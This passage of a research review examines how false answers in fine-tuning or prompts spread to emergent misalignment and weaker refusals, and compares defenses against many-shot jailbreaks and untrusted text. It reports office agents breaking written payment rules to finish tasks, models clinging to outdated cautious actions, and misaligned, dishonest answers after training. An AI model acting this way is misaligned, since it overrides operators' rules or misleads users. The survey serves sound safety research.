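| 5 (worst) | 240 | Floating in the Gulf of Mexico |

The rating covers the reasoning as well as the result. The answer 240 ranks as worse than 324 because the model misread both quantities in the problem and then multiplied by a number it made up.

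The team fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.6-27B on each level, and control copies on correct answers. The training data contained only questions and answers, without the instruction to be wrong. The team then asked each copy unrelated questions from earlier research on emergent misalignment. After training on the mildest errors in mathematics, 4% of the answers were misaligned, compared with over 60% after training on the worst. Scores on a general knowledge test changed little, so lost ability doesn't explain the rise.

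To measure the model's beliefs, the team wrote multiple-choice questions that listed the true answer and one wrong answer from each level. They rotated the options so that position would not matter and recorded the probability the model gave each one. The less probability the model gave a level of wrong answers before it was trained on them, the more misaligned it became afterward. The correlation was above 0.8 in all four subjects on one set of test questions and above 0.7 on another.

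With only five levels per subject, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, so the agreement among four subjects is more convincing than any single subject's result. The experiment also can't separate the effect of disbelief from that of other differences between levels, since the worst answers contain more errors and make less sense.

### Stating one answer and preferring another

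After training, the model's answers to open questions were about as wrong as its training answers, but on multiple-choice questions it still gave the true answer the highest probability. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call this kind of mismatch internal inconsistency and propose that it causes the misalignment.

The second measure of belief was a truthfulness probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. The more wrong the training answers were, the less clearly the probe separated them from true answers after training. So the probe and the multiple-choice probabilities also gave conflicting results.

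The probe may work less well after this kind of training. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a forum post, reports that training on false facts makes true and false statements harder to separate with any linear classifier. Sturgeon and colleagues allowed for this by training a new probe for each fine-tuned model. On a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones, emergent misalignment in Llama 3.3 70B raised the score of false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28, while fine-tuning the model to play a historical figure raised the score of that figure's false beliefs by 0.05.

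That result complicates the idea that misaligned models recognize their false claims as false. The misaligned Llama defended its false claims 56% of the time when challenged, compared with 14% for the historical characters. But it was trained on bad medical advice, and the test statements were about other subjects, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

### One false fact, written in two ways

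Villegas-Suarez and colleagues then changed a single fact at a time, as a developer might when updating a model. They chose 12 facts that Qwen3.6-27B clearly held to be true, such as the result of the Brexit referendum, and wrote three sets of answers for each:

- For the *true* set, the model writing the answers received a description of what really happened.
- For the *instructed-false* set, it received an instruction to answer incorrectly, on the basis that Britain had voted to remain, and never to acknowledge that this was false.
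- For the *immersive-false* set, it received a description of a world in which the false outcome had happened, with the consequences, and a statement that it knew this to be true.

The team deleted these instructions before training, so the model being trained was never given the description of the other world, only answers written by a model that had been given it.

Both false sets taught the model to state the false fact, but the instructed set made it more misaligned. This held for all 12 facts on one set of test questions and for 11 on the other, where the two versions of a fact about mitochondria tied. If the framing made no difference, all 12 differences would be in the same direction only about once in 2,000 experiments. The gap was widest for the facts about Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean, and almost disappeared for some news items, such as Jon Fosse's Nobel Prize.

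To explain the differences between facts, the team used the probe to calculate how much of the original belief survived training:

$$\text{surviving belief} = \frac{\text{mean score of true statements} - \text{mean score of false statements}}{\text{standard deviation of scores on unrelated text}}$$

A positive value means the true version still scores higher. Among the instructed-false models, misalignment rose with surviving belief (correlation 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on the other). Among the immersive-false models, the correlation was 0.80 without the Pluto model, which was more misaligned than its surviving belief predicted. In most of the immersive-false models, the false version had come to score higher. This fits the finding in *Believe It or Not* (2025) that consistency with a described world and direct restatement of the false fact mattered much more for implanting beliefs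 than realistic documents or credible sources.

Surviving belief can't fully explain the misalignment, because immersive-false models were less misaligned even when their surviving belief was the same. The probe results from the two experiments also conflict. With single facts, misalignment was highest where the probe still favored the truth, but with the five levels of wrong answers, the probe favored the truth less as misalignment rose. "Internal inconsistency" covers both patterns only because it can mean a conflict between any two of the three measures.

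A difference in apparent honesty would explain the framing effect more simply. Someone who knowingly states a falsehood is lying, but the same statement would be honest from someone living in a world where it is true. If training selects a character, false answers given on instruction would make the Assistant more like a liar. The changes in the models trained on the five levels fit this, since their activations moved most toward dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism. But this explanation requires the liar's attitude to show in the answers themselves, and there is little evidence that it does. A word-count classifier told the two sets of false answers apart 89% of the time, but only 60% on a fact it had not seen, where guessing gets 50%.

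### Whether refusals weakened

The questions in these experiments were mostly harmless, so misaligned answers to them are weak evidence about refusals. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested refusals separately for two of the facts, using 313 harmful requests, and scored how harmful each reply was. The average score was 0.042 after training on the instructed-false version of Brexit and 0.020 after training on the true version. For Germany's cannabis law the order reversed, with 0.018 after the false version and 0.038 after the true one. All the scores were close to zero. Training that made the model's other answers more misaligned had no consistent effect on how it handled harmful requests.

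Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller and older model, behaved differently. According to the paper's appendix, it lost its refusals at the mildest level of wrongness, where an arithmetic answer might be 110 instead of 108. Perhaps even slight errors can destroy refusals in a weak model, or perhaps any fine-tuning on short, compliant answers would have done the same, with or without errors. The appendix doesn't report how the copy trained on correct answers handled harmful requests, so the loss of refusals alone doesn't show which explanation is right. The second seems more likely, because misalignment grew as the answers became more wrong, while the refusals were already gone at the mildest level.

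In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured how training on correct answers affects refusals. They trained eight chat models on 1,600 harmless examples at a time, about as many as in the study of wrong answers. One of their five datasets was GSM8K, the same collection of arithmetic problems, with its correct solutions. After training on this set, harmful compliance stayed within a few points of its starting level in every model except OLMo-2-13B, where it rose by 23 to 35 points. General instruction data did more damage. Training on Alpaca or Dolly, two popular collections of everyday requests with helpful answers, typically raised harmful compliance by 22 points.

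*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety after training on GSM8K in Llama-3.1-8B, a model that kept its refusals in Cao and colleagues' experiments, so the details of training evidently matter. Neither paper gives a result for Qwen2.5-7B after training on correct answers. Without that comparison, the model's loss of refusals is not good evidence that the false answers were the cause.

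Cao and colleagues also tested what had changed inside the models, using a probe trained before fine-tuning to separate harmful from harmless requests. They applied it to 138 fine-tuned models. At the last word of the request, the probe worked as well as before in all of them, including models that complied with most harmful requests. At the last token before the reply, it now missed a median of 39% of the harmful requests in the models whose refusals had weakened. These models still represented the requests as harmful but were less likely to refuse them. If a page of false sums weakened refusals in the same way, researchers would have to probe just before the reply to detect the change, because a probe at the end of the weapon request would show nothing unusual.

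### Wrong advice and true answers that cause harm

An earlier study found that subtly wrong advice and obviously wrong advice misaligned a model almost equally. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on advice in eight fields, including health, law, mathematics and science. For each field they wrote a correct version, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Correct advice did not misalign the model, so fine-tuning itself was not the cause. Both wrong versions misaligned it, the subtle one slightly more.

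This seems to contradict the steep rise from 4% to over 60%, but the scoring may account for some of the difference. Wang and colleagues counted absurd or satirical answers as incoherent and replaced them with new samples. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more of these answers, so the scoring may have hidden some of their misbehavior. "Subtle" also describes how the advice looks to a reader. GPT-4o wrote the subtly wrong advice on request and may have represented it as false just as strongly as the obvious kind, but the team did not measure this. Some of the advice was also harmful, such as telling people never to see a doctor, so only the wrong answers in fields like mathematics are close to harmless altered rules.

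In the same study, a version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary one, so the effect does not depend on breaking down refusals. Misalignment also appeared when the team used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers. Because a reward is only a number and has no wording, this result weakens one objection to all the experiments with prewritten answers, which is that a model told to be wrong might pass on some bad intent through its wording.

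Training can produce bad behavior even when the training answers are correct. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained four small models on answers that are right in one setting, then tested the models in settings where the same answers would be wrong. For example, advice to keep research data is sensible, but advice to keep an app's user data can violate people's privacy.

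| Training answers | Test questions | Misaligned before | Misaligned after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing farm animals by sex | Equal treatment of people | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping and sharing research data | Users' private data | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Risky acts by animals or soldiers | People's physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

No more than 2% of the answers to the usual questions for emergent misalignment were misaligned. The damage was limited to the area that resembled the training data, and a general safety test would have missed it.

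Bakman and colleagues traced this to similar activations. The training and test questions produced similar activations before training, and training then shifted both in the same direction. When the team reduced the similarity during training, misalignment fell in most cases. Sums have little in common with requests for weapon instructions, so this mechanism gives no reason to expect false answers to sums to affect how a model handles such requests. It gives more reason to expect spread from flipped labels on a hate speech task, because the texts are close to what safety training covers. A test that uses only film reviews could miss such spread.

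### The same prediction for prompts

If the difference between lying and describing another world matters in prompts too, false answers should spread less to safety behavior when the prompt describes a coherent world where they are true. By Bayes' rule, each answer multiplies the odds that the speaker is a liar by how much more likely a liar is to give that answer than an honest speaker is.

Suppose the odds that a speaker is a liar start at 1 to 1,000, and a liar is three times as likely as an honest speaker to give each false answer without context. Eight such answers multiply the odds by 3<sup>8</sup>, or 6,561, to about 6.6 to 1. In a fictional world where the answers are true, an honest speaker is just as likely as a liar to give them, so the odds stay at 1 to 1,000.

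No published experiment seems to have tested this prediction. The false-belief demonstrations that changed Gemini's answers were bare assertions, and none were set in a fictional world. The closest evidence comes from Lampinen and colleagues, who found that science fiction stories affected Gemma 3's representation of truth much less than role-play did, but their comparison did not include refusals.

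The training result may not carry over to prompts. Bakman and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Mayne and colleagues that training a model on documents that flag a claim as false can make it more likely to treat the claim as true. A similar label had the opposite effect in Liu and colleagues' test of prompts, where bad advice marked as negative examples produced no misaligned answers.

Prompts also rarely change what a model represents as true. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put false facts in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B. On simple questions, the model stated them as its own knowledge only 9% of the time. When it answered based on a false fact, it almost always named the prompt as the source. While it processed such answers, its activations pointed toward words such as "false" and "wrong". Sturgeon and colleagues found that personas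 built from examples in a prompt hardly changed a model's representation of truth.

Prompts can therefore help separate the two explanations. If a fictional world reduces misalignment only because the model comes to believe in it, the reduction should mostly disappear in prompts, where belief hardly changes, but it should remain if the world works by making the speaker look honest. Researchers could put the same eight false answers in two prompts, one with a description of a world where they are true and one with an unrelated story of equal length. The unrelated story is necessary because fiction alone might affect refusals. For false sums, the description can be a single line that defines "+" as "add the numbers, then add one", which makes every sum in the prompt correct.

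Sutradhar and Roger also found a way to change whether a model believes a false fact without changing the prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about 10,000 false facts, with each document's fact stated in the prompt. The fine-tuned model stated new false facts as its own knowledge 86% of the time, and its activations no longer marked them as false. Researchers could give the original and fine-tuned models the same false fact, followed by the same harmful requests, to test whether believing a falsehood changes how often a model refuses. They would also need to test both models with a true fact, because the fine-tuning could have changed how often the model refuses regardless of the prompt.

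## Defenses and their costs

Developers have several ways to keep text in a prompt from weakening a model's refusals. They can label where the text came from, add examples of refusals, train the model on attacks, or change its activations. Researchers built nearly all of these defenses to counter harmful examples. Nobody appears to have tested whether any of them protects refusals after harmless altered rules, so the evidence in this section is indirect. A defense can also stop a model from following legitimate rules in its prompt. If a model ignored its prompt, false sums there could not affect its refusals, but it also couldn't learn that a company uses priority 1 for its least urgent support tickets.

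### Labeling text as evidence

A chatbot's operator can place a system message before the conversation, and models are trained to give it priority over users' messages. Liu and colleagues tested whether a system message could stop Gemini 3.1 Pro from picking up bad advice in a user's message. Some user messages openly asked the model to continue in the style of the advice, and others backed up that request with a false claim of authority. The team sent each user message both alone and with a system message that marked the advice as untrusted evidence. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to 35 unrelated questions.

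| Advice and attack | No system message | With system message |
|---|---|---|
| Finance, open request | 53.3% | 0% |
| Finance, false authority | 40.0% | 0% |
| Sports, open request | 49.5% | 0% |
| Sports, false authority | 56.2% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 105 answers, so where none were misaligned, the true rate could still be as high as 3.5%. In another version, tags in the user's message marked the advice as untrusted data. Without a system message to explain the tags, the open request still produced misaligned answers almost half the time, while the false claim of authority did so only 13% to 16% of the time. Adding the system message brought all these rates to zero as well.

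Gemini could still use information in the marked text. When the team asked for a verification code that appeared only there, it gave the right code in all 64 attempts with each defense, even though the text was also designed to make it report the code as invalid. Without a system message, it gave the right code only 15 times under one such attack.

Liu and colleagues don't present this as a general defense against hostile text. The system message changes both the apparent source of the advice and the priority of the instructions, so the experiment can't show which change matters. They tested only Gemini, and they didn't try attacks designed to defeat the message or spread over several turns.

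False beliefs are the closest thing to a harmless altered rule in this study. In a preliminary run without the system message, false beliefs led to misalignment in 52.4% of coherent answers under the open request and 33.3% under the false authority. But the paired test covered only finance and sports, and every attack included an explicit instruction to imitate the text.

Finding a code in a block of text is also much easier than learning a rule from it. If a system message marks the false sums as untrusted evidence, the model might answer 6 even when the user wants 7. An operator could avoid this by labeling only web pages and tool outputs, and leaving its own demonstrations unmarked. This is harder when users paste in text, because the same message may contain a rule they want followed and a document they only want summarized.

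### Adding examples of refusal

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced an early defense, In-Context Defense, in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*. To strengthen refusals, they put one or two harmful requests, each followed by a refusal, before the user's request. Against adversarial suffixes, this reduced Llama-2's harmful compliance rate from 21% to 0%.

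To explain why so few examples might be enough, they described the model as a mixture of a harmful part, with weight λ, and a safe part. Suppose that each refusal in the demonstrations is at least *e*<sup>Δ</sup> times as likely under the safe part as under the harmful one. To bring the expected harmfulness of the next answer within ε of the safe part's level, it is then enough to have

$$k \ge \frac{1}{\Delta}\left(\ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{1-\lambda} + \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

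refusals in the prompt. With invented values of λ = 0.01, Δ = 2 and ε = 0.05, the right side is 1.85, so two refusals are enough. Safety training makes λ small, so the middle term nearly disappears.

The calculation assumes that the prompt contains no harmful examples. If each harmful example shifts the odds as far as a refusal does, but in the other direction, a prompt with 32 harmful examples would need about 32 refusals to cancel them. That fits the weak results of In-Context Defense in a later paper, *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compared it with a new method, SafeEnd. SafeEnd adds a single harmful request and its refusal after the user's request instead of before it. The table shows harmful compliance rates under many-shot jailbreaking.

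| Model | No defense | In-Context Defense | SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 55.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 34.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 9.7% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 9.8% | 4.2% |

The paper is inconsistent about how many harmful examples were used to get these rates. It gives 32 for the whole comparison, but elsewhere it reports that Qwen's undefended rate was 22.0% with 32 examples and reached 39.5% only with 256. In a separate test with up to 256 examples, SafeEnd kept the rate at or below 4.2% in all four models.

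Chen and colleagues explain many-shot jailbreaking as a gradual drift in the model's activations. They recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B at the end of a harmful request and plotted them on a two-dimensional map made from ordinary harmful and harmless requests. After one harmful example, the request was still among the harmful requests, which the models normally refuse. It moved steadily with more examples, and after 16 it was among the harmless ones. The plot shows only harmful examples, so part of the drift could come from the length of the prompt or the run of compliant answers.

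On their account, reading the examples has nearly the same effect on the activations as a small step of training on them would have. If *Z*(*x*) stands for the activations for a request *x*, θ for the model's weights and *L<sub>i</sub>* for the training error on example *i*, the shift is approximately

$$\Delta Z(x) \approx -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta Z(x)\,\nabla_\theta L_i$$

Here η is the step size, and each ∇<sub>θ</sub> measures how a quantity changes with the weights. Chen and colleagues then add the shift from the safety example to the shift from the harmful ones. They argue that a single refusal can outweigh many harmful answers because safety training has made the refusal's effect unusually concentrated.

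The account has several problems. The formula divides by *N*, so it averages the examples' effects, and 256 similar examples should shift the activations no further than one does unless η also grows. It therefore doesn't explain why longer attacks work better. A sum of shifts also doesn't depend on the order of the examples, but Llama-3.1-8B complied with 58.0% of requests when the safety example came at the start of the prompt, 42.5% when it came in the middle of the attack and 4.2% when it came at the end. Finally, these models compute the activations at each token only from that token and earlier ones, so an example added after the request can't change the activations at the request and must act on the tokens that follow. The simplest explanation for SafeEnd's success may be that models give more weight to recent examples, as they did with flipped labels and with mixtures of harmless and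 harmful examples.

Since the prompt now ends with a refusal, the model might repeat it or respond to the added request instead of the user's. This could explain why SafeEnd reduced compliance to zero in every test of two multi-turn attacks. But the model evidently still answers ordinary requests. Needless refusals by Llama-3.1-8B rose only from 9.0% to 9.2% on one set of harmless prompts and from 8.0% to 8.4% on another, and its score on arithmetic problems fell from 78.1% to 77.8%.

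Chen and colleagues tested SafeEnd only against attacks with harmful content. If false sums weakened refusals, a refusal placed after the weapon request would probably help, whatever the cause. It is less clear whether the model would still follow an altered rule that the user wants it to follow. The refusal would come between the last false sum and the model's answer, and recent examples have the most influence, so the model might go back to ordinary addition. A researcher could test this by adding the SafeEnd example after "3+3=" and counting how often the model still answers 7.

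### Training on many-shot attacks

Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training made models less likely to give harmful answers at first but didn't slow their learning from harmful examples. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, got a different result by training on the attacks. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 conversations. Some contained a long run of bad assistant replies followed by a proper one. In these, the training rewarded only the last reply. Others were ordinary conversations or number sequences to continue, included to preserve the model's normal abilities.

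They combined this with input sanitization, in which the operator removes from a user's text the special markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. An attacker then has to imitate the markers with made-up tags, which the model may be less likely to treat as real. Half of the attacks in the training data used such tags.

The effect shows up in the power law for many-shot attacks. If *E* is the average negative log-probability of a harmful answer after *n* examples, and the constant *K* is zero, taking logarithms of the power law gives a straight line:

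$$\log E = \log C - \alpha \log n$$

The intercept is log *C* and the slope is −α. A negative slope means each additional example makes the harmful answer more likely, and a slope of zero means it makes no difference. The table compares the original and fine-tuned models on sanitized attacks.

| Attack | Original slope | Fine-tuned slope | Original intercept | Fine-tuned intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
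| Harmful requests, same source as training | −0.022 | −0.013 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Harmful requests, second source | −0.003 | 0.003 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Harmful requests, third source | −0.007 | 0.001 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Insulting the user | −0.013 | 0.005 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Training changed the intercepts only slightly but removed the downward slope in three of the four cases. Ackerman and Panickssery believe their result differs from Anil and colleagues' because their own training data included attacks with made-up tags. They write that without those attacks, the fine-tuned model doesn't generalize beyond its training set.

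The fine-tuned model also gave appropriate replies more often. After 48 unsanitized examples from the first source, two AI judges found 98% of its replies appropriate, compared with 54% to 56% of the original model's. For insults, the share of appropriate replies rose from 3% or 4% to at least 97%. Ackerman and Panickssery tested prompts of at most 8,192 tokens, so it is unknown whether the slope stays flat over the hundreds of examples that fit into longer prompts.

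To check that the model could still learn from its prompt, the researchers gave it rows of zeros and ones, each followed by a row of the words "even" and "odd", with no instructions. The fine-tuned model learned the task essentially as well as the original. This is encouraging, but the task teaches a new pattern without contradicting what the model had already learned, so it can't show whether the model would still follow flipped labels or false sums. A model that has learned not to imitate a run of bad replies might also not imitate a run of wrong sums.

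The training made the model's replies in long, harmless conversations slightly worse. When two judges compared replies from the two models, they preferred the original model's 52% to 59% of the time and the fine-tuned model's only 18% to 23%. The fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists. However, it refused fewer harmless requests than the original, so a model can become more resistant to attacks without refusing more harmless requests. Other training methods have increased needless refusals. In tests by Chen and colleagues, MUSE raised them in Llama-3.1-8B from 9% to 28% on one set of prompts.

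Training could in principle help with harmless examples too. Such examples slightly increased OLMo's harmful compliance before preference optimization, but not after it. However, those examples contained no altered rules.

### Changing activations and removing attention heads

Ackerman and Panickssery also tried steering with directions in the activations that separate the assistant's own words from the user's. They hoped that a model would resist bad examples if it recognized that it hadn't written them. They varied the layers, directions and strength, but the intervention was always either too weak to stop the attack or strong enough to disrupt ordinary in-context learning as well. Training the model with the directions added didn't reliably do better than fine-tuning alone. Liu and colleagues tried to steer gpt-oss-20B away from misaligned answers, but their directions worked no better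 than random ones.

Removing attention heads is the only one of these defenses that researchers have tested on harmless altered rules, though they measured its effect on the altered task, not on refusals. Halawi and colleagues removed five heads in GPT-J that copy labels from the prompt, which recovered part of the accuracy the model had lost to false labels. This helps when the labels are mistakes, but it makes the model worse at its task when a company has reversed the labels deliberately.

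In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, disabling six attention heads in Gemma-2 returned it from off-by-one addition to ordinary addition. The same heads also help with a cipher and with addition in base 8, both of which have legitimate uses, so disabling them as a defense could impair useful abilities. The heads apply a shift that the model has inferred from the examples, and the experiments give no evidence that they respond differently to an error than to a convention.

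Removing the heads that carry altered rules would probably leave other kinds of in-context learning intact. In Llama-2, the heads that carry "+1" are all in layers 29 to 31, while earlier work found that the heads for simple mappings, such as from a country to its capital, are all before layer 20. A developer who removed the "+1" heads might therefore keep much of the model's ability to learn from examples but lose many of the altered rules that users want it to follow.

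Removing these heads might not protect refusals either, if false sums weaken them by making the assistant seem unreliable.

### When the usual safe action becomes harmful

Defenses that make models hold more firmly to what they learned in training could make an existing weakness worse. Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, studied cases in which new facts make a normally safe action harmful. In one scenario, a process is writing a lot of data to a company's file server when a compression job is scheduled, so the cautious choice is to log the activity and wait for human review. Then a monitor shows that the process is scrambling thousands of files and adding ".locked" to their names. Waiting is now dangerous, so the model should stop the process at once.

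The main test used 351 multiple-choice dilemmas about AI systems, involving conflicts over self-preservation, scarce resources or human oversight. Choi and Kwon gave 12 models each dilemma with and without an update that changed the best answer. For comparison, they did the same with 200 questions about everyday common sense. Their measure is

$$P(\text{usual answer after the update} \mid \text{usual answer before it})$$

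so it counts only the cases that a model got right before the facts changed.

The models kept the outdated answer in 32.4% of the safety dilemmas and 15.1% of the commonsense questions, a gap of 17.4 points before rounding. All 12 models did worse on safety, but the gap ranged from 0.8 points in Qwen3-32B to 55.8 in Llama-3.1-8B. Without Llama-3.1-8B, the average gap was 13.9 points. Differences between the questions could explain part of the gap. When the researchers compared 73 pairs of safety and non-safety scenarios with similar wording and length, the gap in four models was 11.9 points, and two of those models accounted for most of it.

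Many of these failures occurred even though the model could predict the harm. Choi and Kwon asked three of the models what the usual action would lead to after the update, and the models predicted the harmful result in 271 of the 320 cases they had failed (84.7%). GPT-5.4 predicted the consequences correctly about as often in the cases it failed (94.2%) as in those it handled correctly (94.0%), so understanding them better wouldn't have helped it much. In written explanations from 11 models, the most common pattern was to reject a whole type of action regardless of the situation.

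These dilemmas show that a model can stick too closely to its usual behavior, which a test that rewards only resistance to the prompt would count as a success. However, they involve neither altered rules taught by examples nor requests that a model should refuse. The scoring is also open to dispute, because Choi and Kwon judge actions by their immediate consequences. Someone who thinks an AI system should never take certain actions without approval would count some of these failures as correct.

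The study also suggests that labeling can make models more likely to rely on outdated information. Choi and Kwon repeated the test on seven models with a system message that described the updates as unverified. The share of outdated answers rose from 25.0% to 44.4% on average, and from 17.2% to 78.1% in Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same model gave no misaligned answers when Liu and colleagues labeled bad advice as untrusted. Doubting an unverified report is often sensible, but if the report is true, a model that has been warned against it will more often take the harmful action.

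Calling the updates verified lowered the rate only to 22.5%. Telling the models to work out the best action again from the current facts lowered it to 19.9%, and all seven models improved at least somewhat. In a separate set of 24 realistic cases, where the updates came from sensors or monitoring software, models rarely stuck with the outdated action. A label that names the source of a text may therefore be safer than one that only casts doubt on it, although the two sets of cases differ in other ways.

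The 24 cases also show a weakness of outside filters, which check a model's proposed actions. A filter that never reads the false sums should be immune to this kind of spread, but it also misses legitimate changes in the situation. Three filters given only the proposed action caught none of the 24 harmful actions, while a judge also given the current situation caught all of them without blocking any correct action. However, that judge would have to read the same untrusted text as the model.

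### When a legitimate rule comes from a document

Many of the rules that a model should accept come from documents, which are also what an operator would most want to label "untrusted". *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents follow such rules. An agent could finish each of its 97 office tasks only by breaking a rule, such as a requirement for two signatures before a payment, and could not contact anyone for permission. In one version, the rule appeared in an internal document that the task pointed to, and in another the user stated it.

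| Instructions to the agent | Rule in a document | Rule stated by the user |
|---|---|---|
| The task only | 32.2% | 4.7% |
| The task, with pressure to finish it | 43.6% | 8.5% |

Each percentage is the share of runs in which the agent broke the rule, averaged over 12 open models. Lee and colleagues put pressure on the agents by telling them to finish the task and sending them back to work up to six times if they stopped early. Software checked the changes in the simulated office for violations, so the results don't depend on an AI judge.

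The agents had usually seen the rules they broke. In the runs with pressure, 98.3% of violations of document rules came from agents that had displayed the rule before they first used a work tool. In 87 of a sample of 98 such violations, the agent had written the rule in its reasoning. The most common reason for overriding the rule was the user's goal.

The averages combine two distinct groups of models. Without pressure, six models broke document rules in 50% to 66% of their runs, and the other six did so in 0.5% to 6.2%. For gpt-oss-120b, the rate was 64.9% when the rules came from a document and 12.9% when the same rules came from the user. The two versions also differed in how the agent learned which items the rule covered. The user's instructions named the items, but with the document the agent had to identify them using its work tools. The study ran the agents in only one software framework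 and tested no proprietary models.

These rules restrict what an agent may do, whereas false sums change the answer to a question. Still, the result complicates the case for labeling documents only as evidence. Agents that already put a user's goal above a written rule might break it even more often if the operator marked the document as untrusted. Liu and colleagues' message worked against advice the model should ignore, but nobody has tested it on a document whose rules the model should obey. Operators may need to tell models which documents have authority over which decisions, since a finance manual can set the rules for payments but not for what counts as a harmful request.

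### Scoring a defense on both counts

A useful defense has to prevent altered rules from spreading to refusals while letting the model follow those rules where they apply. For the first part, it isn't enough to show that harmful compliance falls. Let *H* be the harmful compliance rate after a page of false or true sums. The amount of spread that a defense removes is

$$(H_{\text{false}} - H_{\text{true}})_{\text{no defense}} - (H_{\text{false}} - H_{\text{true}})_{\text{defense}}$$

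Suppose a model without any defense complies with 12% of harmful requests after false sums and 8% after true ones. If a defense lowers the rates to 7% and 3%, the model is safer, but false sums still add four percentage points, so the defense hasn't reduced the spread. If it lowers both rates to 3%, it has eliminated the spread. The published tests of SafeEnd and of training on attacks can't be used to tell these outcomes apart because they don't compare prompts containing false examples with prompts containing true versions of the same harmless examples.

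The second part of the test is how often the model still follows the altered rule on new sums. Disabling the six heads in Gemma-2 stopped the model from following the rule at all, so that intervention fails this part completely, regardless of its effect on refusals. The test should also count refusals of harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would show no spread.

Choi and Kwon combine their own two measures, accuracy before and after the update, in a harmonic mean:

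$$\frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

The harmonic mean of two accuracies is low whenever either accuracy is low. On dilemmas about scarce resources, Llama-3.1-8B was right 96.0% of the time before the update and 12.0% after it. The ordinary average is 54%, but the harmonic mean is 21.3%. The same formula could combine a model's refusal rate with its use of altered rules, but it would give both equal weight. Most developers would accept a few more mistakes on unusual sums to prevent a few more answers to weapon requests, so it is better to report the two results separately and let developers decide how to weigh them.

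The test should also vary where the rule comes from. The defended model should still answer 7 to 3+3 when a user presents the false sums as a pattern to continue, but 6 when the sums come from an unknown web page. It should refuse the weapon request in both cases.
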